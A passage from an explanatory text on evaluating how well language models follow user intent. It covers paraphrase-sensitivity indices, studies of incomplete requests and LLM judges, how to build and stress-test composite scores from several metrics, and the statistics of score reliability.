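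The shares depend partly on the temperature. The models answered at a temperature of 1, which leaves the randomness of their word choice unaltered. At lower temperatures MU fell, especially for the small models, so a developer who runs a model at a low temperature should test it that way. The shares also depend on the choice of intents. For example, one question asks for the average body mass index of various groups of Americans, including adults and college students. The true figures are fairly close together, so even a perfect model would have less intent variance there than on a question about annual production of steel and cotton. Developers can use the index to compare models on the same questions, but an index of 0.6 on one set of questions isn't necessarily better than 0.5 on another.

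Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be sensitivity to meaning. Two people checked 200 paraphrases. One judged that 95% preserved the intent and the other 91%, so a few probably did not. Kunievsky and Evans argue that this is unlikely to affect the comparison between models, because all of them received the same paraphrases. But only a model that detects a slight change in meaning will change its answer in response, so the imperfect paraphrases could count against models that are better at detecting such changes. This may explain a little of the larger models' higher AS.

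A more basic limit is that every intent in the study is stated in the prompt. Someone who wants to know about eggs asks about eggs. The test therefore shows only whether a model reliably picks out what a question literally asks. It doesn't measure whether a model can infer an unstated wish, such as Maya's wish for a message without invented excuses.

The method also works for answers that aren't numbers. For answers that fall into categories, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, and split it into the same three shares. They tried this on decisions about 12 invented loan applicants. Llama 3.3 70B responded strongly to the applicants' circumstances, but its decisions also shifted noticeably with the wording of the bank's instructions. For longer texts, an evaluator must first choose a property to measure, such as how close the answer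 is to an ideal one.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model that always estimates that milk keeps for a year and eggs for ten years would have an index close to 1. Kunievsky and Evans deliberately accept this. In their example, a model trained only on economic data from 2020 gives the same outdated figures however someone words a question about 2023, because it interprets the question correctly but lacks the facts. Separating misinterpretation from missing facts is reasonable for a researcher diagnosing a failure, but the user still gets a wrong answer, so the index can only supplement an accuracy test.

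The two can be combined by scoring each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, then splitting the variance of those scores. AS then shows how much a user's chance of a correct answer depends on phrasing. But a high IS is no longer a good sign, because it means the model is right about some things and wrong about others, so the index shouldn't be calculated from these scores. There is also no variance to split if the model is always right or always wrong.

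Accuracy can hide how sensitive a model is to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave reworded factual and mathematical questions to 13 models from 2025 or earlier, with random variation in the answers turned off. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 got 80.6% right in the original wording and 82.1% right when its most common answer across all the wordings counted. But on 12.7% of the problems, its most common answer differed from its answer to the original wording. Rewording had corrected some wrong answers and made some right answers wrong, and these changes largely cancelled out. Across the 13 models, accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points, while the most common answer differed from the original one on up to 23% of questions.

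A stricter approach is to require success on every version. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ten closely related prompts for each of IFEval's test cases and counted a case as passed only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, from 95.9% to about 78%. Wording can't account for the whole drop, because some variants add another instruction or change the constraint, for example from at least 400 words to around 450, which is harder to meet. Requiring ten passes also lowers scores by itself. A model unaffected by wording, with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator should compare ten paraphrases with ten repetitions of the original prompt.

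### Removing one part of a request

Rewording a prompt tests whether a model recovers an intent that is still fully present in the prompt. Peng tested what happens when part of the intent is missing. The study used 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation, each specified under eight headings. One travel task was to write a five-day guide to New York.

| Part | What the full request specified |
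|---|---|
| What | A five-day travel guide to New York |
| Why | Balance famous sights with less-known places |
| Who | Tourists, including couples and small groups of friends |
| When | Spring or autumn |
| Where | Mainly Manhattan, with trips to other boroughs |
| How to do | Five daily themes, with some free time |
| How much | 15–20 attractions, in 3,000–4,000 words |
| How feel | Exciting, practical and reassuring |

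Peng removed each part in turn except What, because without it there would be no task. Including the full request, this gave eight versions of each task. Six models answered the Chinese versions, and three of them also answered English and Japanese versions, for a total of 2,880 answers.

DeepSeek-V3, one of the six models, judged all of them. It gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 for how well the answer met the user's goal. It also gave each part of the answer a structure score and a fidelity score, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The structure score shows whether the answer covers that part at all, and the fidelity score shows whether the content matches the full request. A guide that has a budget section but the wrong budget gets credit for structure but not for fidelity.

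The weighted fidelity score combines the eight fidelity scores:

*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₈*f*₈,

where *f* is the score for a part, *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to one. Peng set the weights by judging how much each part matters in each kind of task. If all eight were equal, a guide with the wrong length (0), a partly suitable season (0.5) and everything else right would score 6.5/8, or 0.81. Peng treated a score below 0.8 as a deficit.

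Of the 1,440 Chinese answers, 370 (25.7%) had such a deficit and still received the top holistic score. Among the 634 English answers with both scores, the share was 58.6%. In one business task, the full request named two methods of analysis. When that part was missing, DeepSeek-V3 used neither method in its answer, then, as judge, gave that answer a holistic score of 5 out of 5 and a fidelity score of 0.60. The holistic scores did little to separate good answers from excellent ones, since 84.7% of the Chinese answers received a 5.

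A top holistic mark for such an answer may be correct. The judge gave that mark without being told which part of the request was missing, but it scored fidelity against the full request. An answer can therefore be an excellent response to the incomplete request the model received and still match the full request poorly.

It is also unclear how many of the deficits came from the missing parts. In 795 of the 2,520 cases with a part removed, fidelity was at least 0.7, and it averaged 0.118 higher than with the full request. In the other 1,725 cases, it averaged 0.061 lower. Removing a part therefore lowered fidelity by only about 0.005 on average across all 2,520 cases. Either the models missed much of the intent even when the prompt stated all of it, or the judge's scores were too noisy to show the effect of the removal.

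Removing a part lowered the structure score in 78–89% of the tests, depending on the language, but fidelity in only 0–22%. This is hard to reconcile with Peng's conclusion that models usually rebuild the missing section but fill it with generic content. If they did, one would expect fidelity to fall more often than the structure score.

### What the human raters found

Two people graded 60 of the answers without knowing the judge's scores or which part was missing. Their grading was meant to show that the answers with top marks and low fidelity really were worse. The table gives the average holistic marks.

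| Type of answer | Number | Raters | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top mark, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 3.12 | 5.00 | −1.88 |
| Top mark, fidelity 0.9 or more | 15 | 3.90 | 5.00 | −1.10 |
| Answers to full requests | 10 | 3.90 | 4.90 | −1.00 |
| Mark of 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Peng emphasizes the difference of 1.88 points in the first row. But the raters also scored high-fidelity answers 1.10 points below the judge, so most of the difference comes from the judge being more generous than people to all the answers it rated highly. Only the remaining 0.78 points are specific to the answers with deficits. Both raters scored those answers lower than the high-fidelity ones, by 0.63 and 0.93 points, which is some evidence that the fidelity score detects a real problem.

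The raters are a weak standard, though, because their holistic marks agreed with each other no more often than chance. One rater's marks averaged 3.60 both for answers to full requests and for answers that the judge had marked 3 or less. The cut-off for a deficit also depends on who does the scoring. The raters' fidelity scores averaged 0.72 for answers to full requests, so by their standards a typical answer to a full request would have a deficit too.

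The raters and the judge agreed much more on fidelity (a correlation of 0.70) than on holistic marks (0.25). Part of this gap was inevitable because the judge gave at least 40 of the 60 answers the same holistic mark, which left little variation to correlate with the raters' marks. One rater already knew the eight-part scheme. Peng, who invented the scheme, discloses having co-founded a company that develops software for writing such prompts. A larger check by independent raters would be needed before anyone relied on the 25.7% or 58.6% figures.

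### Whether a model is at fault for intent it never received

Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, argues that a model can't recover a personal detail that is missing from the prompt, and calls the resulting failures "encoding failures on the user side". The supporting theorem assumes that neither the rest of the prompt nor the model's training reveals the detail, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem also covers only a single exchange, with no earlier messages and no chance for the model to ask about the detail.

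If Maya doesn't mention that her landlord is her uncle, a formal message to him is a sensible answer. Comparing the message with everything she wanted measures how far it falls short, which a developer should want to know. But to show that the model made a mistake, an evaluator also has to show that it could have done better with the information it had, for example by guessing the missing detail, asking for it, or telling her what it was assuming.

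Some details are much easier to guess than others. Peng had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 judge, from the tasks' titles and subject areas, which missing parts someone could infer. They never judged the intended audience or the required quantities to be inferable. A model can hardly be faulted for guessing the wrong audience in these tasks, though it may be faulted for not asking. People would be better judges of this than the two models, which disagreed on nearly half of the items.

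Both users and models can have difficulty noticing that a request is missing information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, but missing information leaves no such sign in the text, and a model can fill the gap with an assumed value without telling the user.

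Judging an answer only by the prompt avoids penalizing the model for what it wasn't told, but it can give too much credit to answers to vague requests. In Peng (2026), *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, answers to one-sentence requests in Chinese averaged 4.84 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.53 for detailed requests. The quality score included a mark for meeting constraints, and the short requests had none to break, which Peng calls a "free pass". The short requests also ran at a higher temperature, so the missing constraints may not explain the whole difference. When the judge instead scored how well each answer met the user's goal, it had to guess the goal behind a short request because there was no independent record of it.

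Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, ran a more realistic test of missing information. They first looked at what three junior researchers had left out of their questions to a deep research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes a long report with citations. In 176 cases, the researchers later added information to their question. The original questions most often lacked a period, place or other limit on scope (45%), a technical term (37%), or a preference about the answer (33%). Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in existing benchmark questions, for example by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers".

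Three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, answered both versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the reports against the complete question. Removing the scope or making a technical term vaguer usually lowered the score significantly, while removing a preference usually did not. The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly. A user could therefore get a well-sourced report on a somewhat different question with no obvious reason to doubt it.

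Wen and colleagues also recorded what each agent did about the gap. Most often it showed no sign of noticing. When it did notice, it usually stated an assumption and went ahead without asking. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more points than reports by agents that showed no sign of noticing. Agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. A stated assumption also lets the user see at once when the report answers the wrong question, a benefit this score doesn't measure.

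To measure the model's mistakes separately from how poorly its answer serves the user, an evaluator can show the shortened request to several people who haven't seen the full one and have them write down what they would infer and ask. The evaluator can then judge how well the answer serves the user against the full request, and judge the model more fairly against what these people wrote.

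## Combining several scores into one

Program checks, comparisons and fact checks produce several scores for each model. People who have to pick a model, or decide whether a new version should replace the old one, often want a composite score, which is a single number computed from several scores. The arithmetic is easy, but it involves choices that can determine which model ranks first when two are close.

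This example uses two invented models, each with three scores. The constraint score is the percentage of prompts for which the answer met every constraint, answer quality is the win rate against a fixed baseline, and truthfulness is the percentage of answers in which graders found no false statement.

| | Constraints | Answer quality | Truthfulness | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70.0 |
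| Model B | 70 | 70 | 69 | 69.7 |

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written mainly for people who rank countries, gives a standard order for the choices involved in building a composite score. It starts with a theory of what the composite should measure, followed by the components, missing data, a common scale, weights and a way of combining the scores. The last steps test how much the result depends on these choices. The theory determines which scores to include. A model could do better on a test of medical knowledge without following requests any better, so that test has no obvious place in a composite about intent.

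### Putting the scores on one scale

Using raw percentages assumes that a point is worth the same on every component, which is doubtful here. A quality score of 50 means the model is level with the baseline, while a truthfulness score of 50 would mean half of its answers contain something false. A weaker baseline would also raise both models' quality scores, even if the models stayed the same. Zhang and Hardt (2024) add in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that a component with an unusually wide spread of scores can dominate an average, and that averages reward progress on easy components more than on hard ones.

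There are three common alternatives. Min-max scaling gives the worst model on each component 0, the best 1, and the others a proportionate value in between. A z-score is how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average. Ranking keeps only the order. All three depend on which other models are in the comparison. With only A and B, each method puts A first, because A wins two of the three components and the size of each win no longer matters. The next comparison adds model C, which scores 30, 40 and 50 and is worse than A and B on every component.

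| Scale, with C included | Model A | Model B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | 70.0 | 69.7 | A |
| Min-max | 0.78 | 0.87 | B |
| Z-score | 0.52 | 0.75 | B |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |

Adding C reverses the order of A and B under min-max scaling because C widens the ranges unequally. Before, each lead spanned the whole range of its score. Now A's 20-point lead on constraints is a third of the range and its one-point lead on truthfulness is a twentieth, while B's 20-point lead on quality is still two thirds. Under average rank, A's one-point lead on truthfulness still counts as much as B's 20-point lead on quality.

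Evaluators can avoid this dependence by fixing the end points in advance. Epoch AI is a research group that combines dozens of benchmarks into one index. Its *Included benchmarks* describes setting 0 at the score for random guessing and 1 at the highest score possible given a test's known errors. An early version of the mathematics test FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its main problems, so the highest possible score was 57%, and a model that scored 40% would get 40/57, or about 0.7. Win rates have no equally natural end points, so the evaluator at least has to keep the same baseline.

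### Setting the weights

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the weights determine how much a gain on one score offsets a loss on another. If constraints have twice the weight of truthfulness, a one-point gain on constraints offsets a two-point loss on truthfulness. Equal weights also set a trade-off, of one point for one point, though people often use them to avoid choosing one.

Let *c*, *q* and *t* be the weights for constraints, quality and truthfulness, adding up to one. A's lead over B is then

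20*c* − 20*q* + *t*.

With equal weights, A leads B by 0.33 points. Moving one percentage point of weight from constraints to quality puts B first. If every possible weighting were equally likely, A would come first 52% of the time. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on whether constraints matter more than quality, which the scores don't measure.

The information for setting the weights has to come from users, or from people who know how failures affect them. The OECD's list of methods includes public opinion and budget allocation, in which experts divide a fixed number of points among the components, as well as statistical methods, which have a different purpose. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) weights each public benchmark by the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates the ten best recent models, what share of recent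 models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. This method automatically phases out old tests that every model passes. But Hudson acknowledges that it also gives little weight to a specialised compliance test that few developers report, even if a bank cares about that test most. If every model were truthful 70% of the time, truthfulness would get no weight because it wouldn't separate the models, although users would still mind the other 30%.

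### Choosing a mean

Someone who thinks A's 50 on quality should count heavily against it can use a mean that penalises uneven scores. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. The harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. Kunievsky and Evans used the two-score version of the harmonic mean for their Intent Comprehension Index. Taking the minimum counts only the worst score.

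| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| Geometric mean | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Minimum | 50 | 69 |

B's scores are nearly equal, so its composite hardly changes until the last row. The rules differ in compensation, which is how far a high score can offset a low one. At A's scores, offsetting a one-point loss in quality takes about one extra point on constraints under the arithmetic mean, 1.8 under the geometric mean (90/50) and 3.2 under the harmonic mean (the square of 90/50). Under the minimum, no improvement on constraints can offset the loss.

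With a geometric mean, multiplying every model's score on one component by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the component's units don't matter. Adding the same number to every score can change the ranking, so each component needs a scale with a meaningful zero. A zero on any component makes the composite zero. Z-scores are unsuitable because about half of them are negative.

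### When a strength should not offset a failure

Letting a high score on one component offset a low score on another is reasonable when the user could make the same trade. If Maya gets a warm, well-judged message that is three words too long, she can shorten it, and she would probably prefer it to a stiff one of the right length. But perfect length doesn't make up for an invented bank delay, because she may send the message without noticing the error. For failures like this, a pass threshold is better. The evaluator rejects any model that scores below a minimum on that component and uses the composite score only to choose among the rest.

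When a model must meet a threshold, a small difference in score can decide whether it passes. With a minimum of 60 on every component, A fails and B passes, which may be the right result. With a minimum of 70 on truthfulness, A passes and B fails by one point, even though B's score of 69, measured on 500 prompts, is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Evaluators should therefore set thresholds before they see the scores and test borderline models on more prompts.

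A user also needs each answer to be good in every respect, and no mean can show how often that happens. A's answers fail on constraints 10% of the time, on quality 50% and on truthfulness 30%. The share that pass all three could be anywhere from 10%, if no answer fails on more than one, to 50%, if the failures overlap as much as possible. For B the range is 9% to 69%. To find the real figure, evaluators have to grade the same answers on all three components and count the ones that pass everything. This extends all-or-nothing scoring from one rubric to several kinds of grade.

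*Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built on this principle, in which an acceptable answer must be safe, fit people's values and suit the cultural context. Models specialised in one of the three reached up to 97.6% on a measure of coverage, but their overall alignment scores were only 63% to 66% when all three were required. Because these are different measures, the gap between them doesn't show how much the joint requirement lowers scores, but it does show that a single strong score can be a poor guide to overall alignment.

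### Missing scores and uncertainty

Suppose A's developer doesn't publish A's quality score. If an evaluator averages A's other two scores, its composite rises from 70 to 80, so this rule rewards developers for hiding their worst results. Filling the gap with the average of B's and C's quality scores gives A a composite of 71.7, which is still higher than the 70 it would get with its real score.

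Public data usually has gaps like this. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled only 10.3% of the model-by-benchmark table. They tested several composites by how well each predicted the models' order on held-back benchmarks. The main factor extracted after filling the gaps with averages had a correlation of 0.65 with the held-back rankings, while a similar factor fitted only to the existing scores reached 0.78. Running the missing test is better than either method when evaluators can do it.

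Uncertainty in the component scores also makes the composite uncertain. If each score for A and B comes from a separate set of 500 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their arithmetic means is about ±3.2 points. A leads by 0.3 points, and confirming a lead that small would take about 45,000 prompts per component. When the same answers supply all three scores, the evaluator should resample whole prompts and keep each answer's grades together, because an answer that fails in one way may be more likely to fail in another.

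### Scores that repeat one another

Suppose the evaluator adds a second constraint test, and A and B again score 90 and 70. With equal weights on all four scores, A's mean becomes 75.0 and B's 69.8. A now leads by more than 5 points because constraints count twice, even though the second test added little new information.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured how common such repetition is. Their statistic, effective dimensionality, starts from the separate directions in which models' scores vary. If the variances along these directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it equals

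(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The measure equals 1 when all the variation lies in one direction and *k* when *k* directions share it equally. For two standardized scores with correlation *r*, the formula simplifies to 2/(1 + *r*²), so two uncorrelated scores count as 2 and two scores correlated at 0.96 count as 1.04.

Sha and Zhao calculated the effective dimensionality of the six benchmark scores that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, averaged on a 2024 leaderboard. Across 4,576 models, it was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, one of reasoning and one of knowledge, correlated at 0.96. Dropping the knowledge benchmark hardly changed the effective dimensionality, but it moved the leading model to fourth place and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 ranks. The least redundant benchmark was IFEval, the only one about following instructions. The overall average therefore mostly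 measured things other than how well models follow user intent.

The top of the ranking was sensitive to the choice of weights. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, and a different model came first in 38% of them. That figure includes weightings that few people would defend. It was 12% when the weights were close to equal and 63% when they were very uneven. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark, so the overall winner would have been a poor choice for a developer who wanted a model for mathematics.

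Benchmarks that test different skills can still have a low effective dimensionality, because larger models tend to be better at everything, which makes the scores rise together. The figure also depends on the models compared. Among similarly ranked models, it fell to 1.4 in the upper middle of the leaderboard and rose again to about 2.5 among the strongest, which are the ones most developers choose between. Averaging task scores can also hide variety. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, found that one factor explained 67.1% of the variation between benchmark averages but only 32.0% of the variation between individual tasks, though some of the extra variety among tasks is presumably due to chance.

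Evaluators can keep a redundant test, since a second measurement of the same thing reduces noise. They can average the two constraint tests and give the result the weight of one component. Lin and Lin do something similar automatically by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they listed some benchmarks several times, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. Their method did not make the ranking better at predicting held-back results.

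### How closely one number can track two scores

When two component scores are negatively correlated, there is a limit to how well any composite can represent both. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be two scores with correlation *r* across the models, and let *c* be a composite of them, with all three scaled to variance 1.

1. The variance of *s*₁ + *s*₂ is 1 + 1 + 2*r*, so its standard deviation is √(2 + 2*r*).
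2. Because everything is standardized, the correlation of *c* with *s*₁ plus its correlation with *s*₂ equals the covariance of *c* with *s*₁ + *s*₂.
3. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so this sum is at most √(2 + 2*r*).
4. The smaller of the two correlations is at most half the sum, which is √((1 + *r*)/2).

Among positive weights, only equal weights reach this ceiling. Sha and Zhao prove the ceiling for weighted sums of the two scores, but the argument above doesn't depend on how *c* was computed, so the ceiling also applies to other means and to combinations with extra components.

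If two scores are unrelated, a composite that tracks both equally well can have a correlation of at most 0.71 with each. Among 188 well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. That lowers the ceiling to 0.42, so the composite would be a weak measure of either. Across all 4,576 models, the same two benchmarks correlated at about +0.5, which raises the ceiling to 0.87. Because the negative correlation is specific to that selection of 188 models, evaluators should calculate *r* for the models they are choosing between.

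### Estimating a single ability

Instead of setting weights, an evaluator can assume that one underlying ability produces all the scores and estimate it. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope shows how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. The same gain takes about 35 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly from the available scores, and gives each model a 90% interval. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at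 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This handles missing scores and tests of unequal difficulty much better than an average does, so it can compare models that never took the same test, but it assumes a single ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, states that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities and gives simplicity as the reason for using one. The assumption fails in some of the paper's own results, where Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that required interpreting images. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its field.

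Those deviations may be the most interesting part for measuring whether a model follows user intent, because a model that is strong in general but ignores what users ask for would have a high index and a few low scores that the index doesn't explain. The index itself shouldn't be used as a measure of instruction following, since none of its current 59 benchmarks is IFEval, IFBench or AdvancedIF.

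The method seems safer within a component than across components. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to individual questions, so the effect of a correct answer on a model's estimated ability depended on the question's difficulty. These estimates predicted a model's rank on a second test of the same ability better than plain accuracy did. Estimating a single ability across all six benchmarks worked worse than estimating a separate ability for each.

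### Letting the components vote

Rank aggregation ranks the models on each component and counts each ranking as a vote. The components don't need a common scale, and an outlying score can't dominate the result. If A and B are the only models, A wins by two votes to one. With three or more models, the procedure has the same problems as an election with several candidates.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z. They then add a fourth model, W, which doesn't change the order of the other three on any task.

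| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

A common rule counts how often each model beats another, over all tasks and opponents. Under this rule, adding a model can change how the others rank. In an example from Zhang and Hardt with nine tasks, X and Y tie with 10 wins each and Z has 7. When a fourth model, W, is added, Y beats it on all nine tasks and X on only six. Y then leads X by 19 wins to 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for X, apparently a slip), although neither model has changed.

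Deciding each pair by majority avoids this, since W doesn't affect how X and Y compare. But X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so no model is best. Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that no rule based only on rankings avoids all such problems. With at least three models, any such rule that accepts every combination of rankings and always gives a consistent order must break at least one of three conditions: no single task dictates the result, a model that wins on every task comes out ahead, and the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

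These problems also occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined a knowledge test with 57 subjects that recorded accuracy, speed and answer length. It found circular majorities in 51 subjects, and in 44 subjects adding one model reversed the order of two others. Because the study was searching for such cases, these counts show that the problems are easy to find but don't measure how often they affect an ordinary ranking.

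Arrow's theorem applies only if any combination of rankings can occur, and the rankings that real metrics produce are more orderly than that. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked. An evaluator can run the same check before relying on a vote.

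Across 18 benchmarks, some based on averages and some on ranks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter. Using a single task avoids this instability entirely, but it measures only one thing.

### Publishing the scores without a total

An evaluator can also publish the separate scores without combining them. Readers can then see that A is better at meeting constraints and B gives better answers, which a composite score would hide. They can also draw any conclusion that doesn't depend on the weights. For example, C is worse than A and B on everything, so it would rank below both under any positive weights.

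Profiles work best when they are short. Hudson profiles 288 models across 38 areas of banking, which suits a bank that already knows which area it needs. But each entry combines several scores, and one benchmark can count towards several entries, so the entries are less independent than they look. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a compromise, with separate indices for fields such as cybersecurity alongside the general index.

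When scores are reported separately, somebody still has to decide how to weigh them, and a reader in a hurry will probably average them with equal weights and ignore differences in scale. For choosing between a few models, a short profile of separate scores with thresholds for serious failures seems the best default. A composite is more useful when a program has to choose among hundreds of training checkpoints, or when a developer tracks one product over time with fixed components and weights. In both cases, the separate scores should appear beside the composite.

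### A sensitivity analysis to repeat

Published leads often depend on choices like these. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared leading models on ten public benchmarks and applied three checks to each lead in average score. The lead had to exceed a fifth of the standard deviation of the two models' score differences across tasks, the leader had to win more than 60% of the tasks, and reversing the order had to require removing more than 20% of the tasks. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. On the 57-subject knowledge test, failures were most common among the top ten models, and using more subjects did not make them rarer.

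The differences between A and B are 20, −20 and 1. Their mean is 0.33 and their standard deviation is 20, so A's lead is less than a fiftieth of the standard deviation and fails the first check. A passes the second check by winning on two of the three components. A can't fail the third check with so few components, because removing even one removes a third of them. In this case, it is more informative to remove each component in turn and look at the results.

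A fuller analysis needs only a table of scores, the grades for each prompt and a short program.

1. Recalculate the ranking with each defensible scale and each defensible mean.
2. Leave out each component in turn.
3. Draw 10,000 random sets of weights. To make every set equally likely, take a random number between 0 and 1 for each component, take minus its logarithm, and divide each result by their total. Count how often each model comes first.
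4. Draw a new sample of prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recalculate the composite, and repeat this 10,000 times. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a free Python package, can also test how a benchmark with many tasks responds to irrelevant changes.

The results for A and B would be roughly as follows, again assuming 500 separate prompts for each score.

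| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean, harmonic mean or minimum | B first |
| Min-max or z-scores, with C included | B first |
| Leave out constraints | B first by 9.5 points |
| Leave out answer quality | A first by 10.5 points |
| Leave out truthfulness | Tie |
| Random weights | A first in 52% of draws |
| New samples of prompts | A first in about 58% of draws |

An evaluator with this table should report that the composite score can't distinguish the two models. Testing more prompts would settle only the last row. The developer can ask its users whether they mind a broken constraint more than a weaker answer, and choose a model on that basis.

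## Checking that a score measures what it claims to

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when evaluators repeat it. Validity is how well a score measures what its users think it measures. A program that counts the words in Maya's message is perfectly reliable, but its count is a poor measure of whether she would send the message. Evaluators usually check reliability first, because a score that changes at random between tests can't measure anything well.

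### Repeating the test

When a test is repeated, the model may answer the same prompts differently, and the evaluators may use different prompts, a different judge or different human raters. Changing one of these at a time shows how much each affects the score.

The effect of the prompts is the easiest to calculate. If a model wins a share *p* of its comparisons on *n* independently chosen prompts, the standard error of its win rate is

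√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error of a win rate is roughly how far the measured rate typically lies from the rate you would get with unlimited similar prompts. For a win rate of 55% on 500 prompts, it is √(0.55 × 0.45/500), or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 51% to 59%. The model is probably better than its opponent, but its lead may be tiny. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

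Asking for several answers to each prompt helps less. For example, a model might pass half of all prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time.

| Test | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one answer each | 2.2 points |
| 500 prompts, five answers each | 1.9 points |
| 2,500 prompts, one answer each | 1.0 point |

The second and third tests both need 2,500 answers, but extra answers to the same prompts can't correct for an unusually easy or hard set of prompts. Extra answers are still worth collecting when prompts are scarce, or when the developer wants to know whether a user who tries again would get a better answer.

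These formulas don't account for differences between graders. On ComplexIF's 1,471 rubric tasks, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points if the tasks are independent. But when Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same answers, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average. A confidence interval calculated only from the prompts is therefore much too narrow for comparing scores from different judges.

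### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for every model, so if two models answer different prompts, one may score higher because its set was easier. Evaluators should give both models the same prompts.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 330 | 45 |
| A fails | 20 | 105 |

A passes 75% of the prompts and B passes 70%. If *b* is the number that only A passes and *c* the number that only B passes, the standard error of the difference is

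√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Here the standard error of the paired difference is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points. If the models had got the same two scores on separate sets of 500 prompts, the standard error would have been 2.8 points and the interval would have run from −0.5 to 10.5, so B could still be better. If developers publish the grade for each prompt as well as the total, other people can make the paired comparison.

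### Several grades from one conversation

The standard error formula assumes that each prompt provides independent evidence. Suppose the 500 comparisons behind the 55% win rate came from 100 conversations with five comparisons each. A model that misunderstands a standing instruction early in a conversation may lose all five comparisons, and those losses are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

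If each conversation supplies *m* grades, and two grades from the same conversation have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the 500 comparisons give about as much information as 227 independent ones. The 95% interval widens to 48.5%–61.5%, so the evaluator can no longer rule out that the models are equally good.

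The same thing happens when one answer gets many grades, or when several tasks have a common origin. ComplexIF's rubric tasks have 10,003 criteria, but Xu and colleagues built them all from 517 AdvancedIF prompts. Resampling whole groups of related grades is a simple way to handle this without estimating *ρ*, because the spread of the results then reflects the grouping.

### Agreement between a judge and people

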